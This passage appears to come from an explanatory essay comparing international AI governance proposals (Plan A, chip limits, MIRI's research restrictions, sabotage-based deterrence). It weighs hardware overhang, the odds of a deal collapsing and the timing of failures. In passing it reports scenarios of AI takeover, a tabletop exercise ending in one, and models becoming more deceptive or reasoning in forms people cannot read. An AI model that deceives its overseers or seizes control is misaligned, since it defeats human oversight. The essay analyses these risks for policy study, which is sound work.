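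Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that nuclear powers have weapons that can survive a first strike, whereas the data centres would be deliberately exposed. In a false alarm, a government might rush to use or destroy them before it lost the chance. Davidson suggests handing the decision to highly reliable AI systems once the overhang becomes large. This would deal with hesitation, but people would have no chance to notice that an alarm was false.

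The comparison still holds in one respect. A government convinced that it was about to lose everything might be willing to destroy the data centres, and a rival could not be sure that it wouldn't. This threat would probably deter an open dash for superintelligence better than a series of gradual, ambiguous steps.

### Who would decide what is too dangerous?

Most disputes would probably concern such doubtful steps. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company that develops AI that can learn continually on the job, which might defeat existing safety techniques. Chinese regulators approve it, but American regulators object. The United States could protest, impose tariffs or, if frightened enough, destroy the compute. In this account, the outcome depends on bargaining, with no court or vote to settle it.

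A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement illustrated the difficulty with a story. An Indian company publishes a method that makes its AI smoother to use, and academics begin to suspect that the method has also made the AI cleverer. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they care about a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time the regulator raises the matter, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later, new tests suggest that the models may have become more deceptive, and the president has to decide whether to risk a war over the results. The reader guessed that such a system could slow progress in methods by no more than half, and that countries willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage.

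Friedman mainly objects that a shared fear of AI doesn't produce terms both countries can accept. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American methods and time to catch up, which Washington would probably reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. An American president would also need Congress, the courts and the private owners of the data centres to cooperate, and Canada and Mongolia would have their own demands. Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as inspections of a few declared civilian sites and joint tests for specific dangers.

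The plan's authors individually put its chance of happening at between 3 and 15 per cent. Kokotajlo guesses that the demand for complete openness in research is the least likely part, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before it approaches China.

### How likely is a collapse?

According to Friedman, the paper's own analysis gives the deal a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The participant in the modelling put the chance at about 50 per cent by 2040. A weakened deal might still prevent an all-out race, so not every impairment would release the whole overhang.

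The timing of failures matters as much as their total probability. If the risk were the same every year, 48 per cent over ten years would be about 6 per cent a year, and more than a third of the failures would come in the first three years, before compute had grown 100-fold. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, argues that enforcement would be weakest at the start and improve as AI got better at detecting lies. In that case, an even larger share of the failures would come early, when there was less compute to release. Governments' growing reluctance to destroy their economies could instead shift failures later.

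Whether a 48 per cent chance of collapse is acceptable depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, another of the plan's authors, gives a near-full-speed race a 75 per cent chance of ending in an AI takeover. Suppose the risk of a takeover is 10 per cent if the deal holds, and that a collapse always ends in one. The total risk is then about 53 per cent, still well below 75. For somebody as pessimistic as Lifland, a hardware overhang therefore can't make the plan riskier than a race.

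Now suppose the race has only a 10 per cent chance of ending in a takeover, and a deal that holds would cut this to 2 per cent. The plan would then do more harm than good if the risk after a collapse were above about 19 per cent, so a jump that doubled the risk of the race would be enough. Davidson makes the same point in general terms, and it explains why people who agree about the mechanism can still disagree about the plan.

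### Chips or methods?

The other arrangements that people have proposed would leave different reserves behind.

| Arrangement | What grows while it lasts | What a country could use if it broke down |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Chips; published methods that nobody may use | 100 times the compute of 2030 by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040, unless a rival destroyed it; the forbidden methods |
| Limit on chips | Methods, slowly | The chips that existed at the start, with better methods already in use |
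| Dismantled chip industry | Possibly methods | Any chips that survived |
| Limits on both large-scale compute and research | Perhaps chips for permitted uses | Existing chips; easy improvements that nobody had looked for |
| Threat of sabotage | Chips and methods | Whatever states had held back for fear of attack |

Davidson leans towards a deal that bans new data centres and chip factories while methods improve slowly. If the deal collapsed, AI could still improve itself on the chips that existed when the deal began, at about the speed it would have reached without a deal, or somewhat faster because its methods would be better. Developers could order more chips, but would have to wait years for most of them.

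It is also easier to relax a limit on chips than to repair a limit on methods. If governments found they needed more compute for safety, they could build it. If they allowed the chips first and then found they couldn't enforce the limit on methods, they would have to persuade the owners to destroy very valuable hardware. One supporter of a limit on chips guessed, in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, that it could gain 15 to 30 years by itself.

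Its main drawback is that methods spread. A secret project could copy a better method, though not a data centre, and no government can take the method back. Better methods might also produce models that reason in a form people can't read, whereas a developer with plenty of chips could use less efficient models that write out their reasoning in words. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's alternative "very reasonable", and Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer. If an overhang is the main worry, a limit on chips is clearly better, because the extra hardware is never built.

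Another participant in the discussion would go further and destroy many existing chips, as well as the chip factories and their machines. They estimated that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive the deal. A Plan A author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had any.

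### Restricting both compute and research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement that restricts both large-scale compute and AI research. The limits on research would prevent companies from building up a stock of methods they were forbidden to use, which would happen under Plan A. But if factories could keep making chips for permitted uses, hardware would still accumulate, and so would easy improvements that nobody had looked for.

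After a breakdown, researchers might not find those improvements quickly. *AI 2040* describes a similar shutdown, called Plan S, in which AI research becomes as disreputable as human cloning and talented people leave the field. But in this scenario existing models keep running, on chips that developers could switch back to training.

The AI Futures Project thinks a shutdown might be better than Plan A, because it is simpler and so harder for inexperienced regulators to get wrong. The group still prefers Plan A, mainly because it expects a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, and safety researchers would have to work with less capable models until then.

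Something like this happened in about two of the authors' trial exercises, in which people play governments and companies. The players limited developers' compute but couldn't see how developers were using it. To be safe, they kept tightening the limit, and safety research made little progress over several years. Then a new administration removed the limit, developers raced to superintelligence, and the AI took over. The players followed rules written by the authors, so the exercises show how such a failure could happen but provide little evidence of how likely it is.

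### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, a form of deterrence that doesn't require a treaty. In the Center for AI Safety's summary, any state that tried aggressively to dominate AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals.

Sabotage could be a more believable threat than the destruction in Plan A, because a government could disable one dangerous project without giving up the data centres its own economy runs on. But the victim might retaliate, and the government would still have to discover the project in time and judge correctly how dangerous it was. It might have to act before it was certain, and so risk starting a war over ordinary research.

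This arrangement would do the least to limit an overhang. States could keep buying chips and improving methods as long as nobody thought they were close to dominance. If one of them later found a way to protect its data centres from sabotage, or stopped believing the threats, it could put everything it had accumulated into a single project. Its rivals would have large reserves too, and no agreement under which they could check what it was doing.
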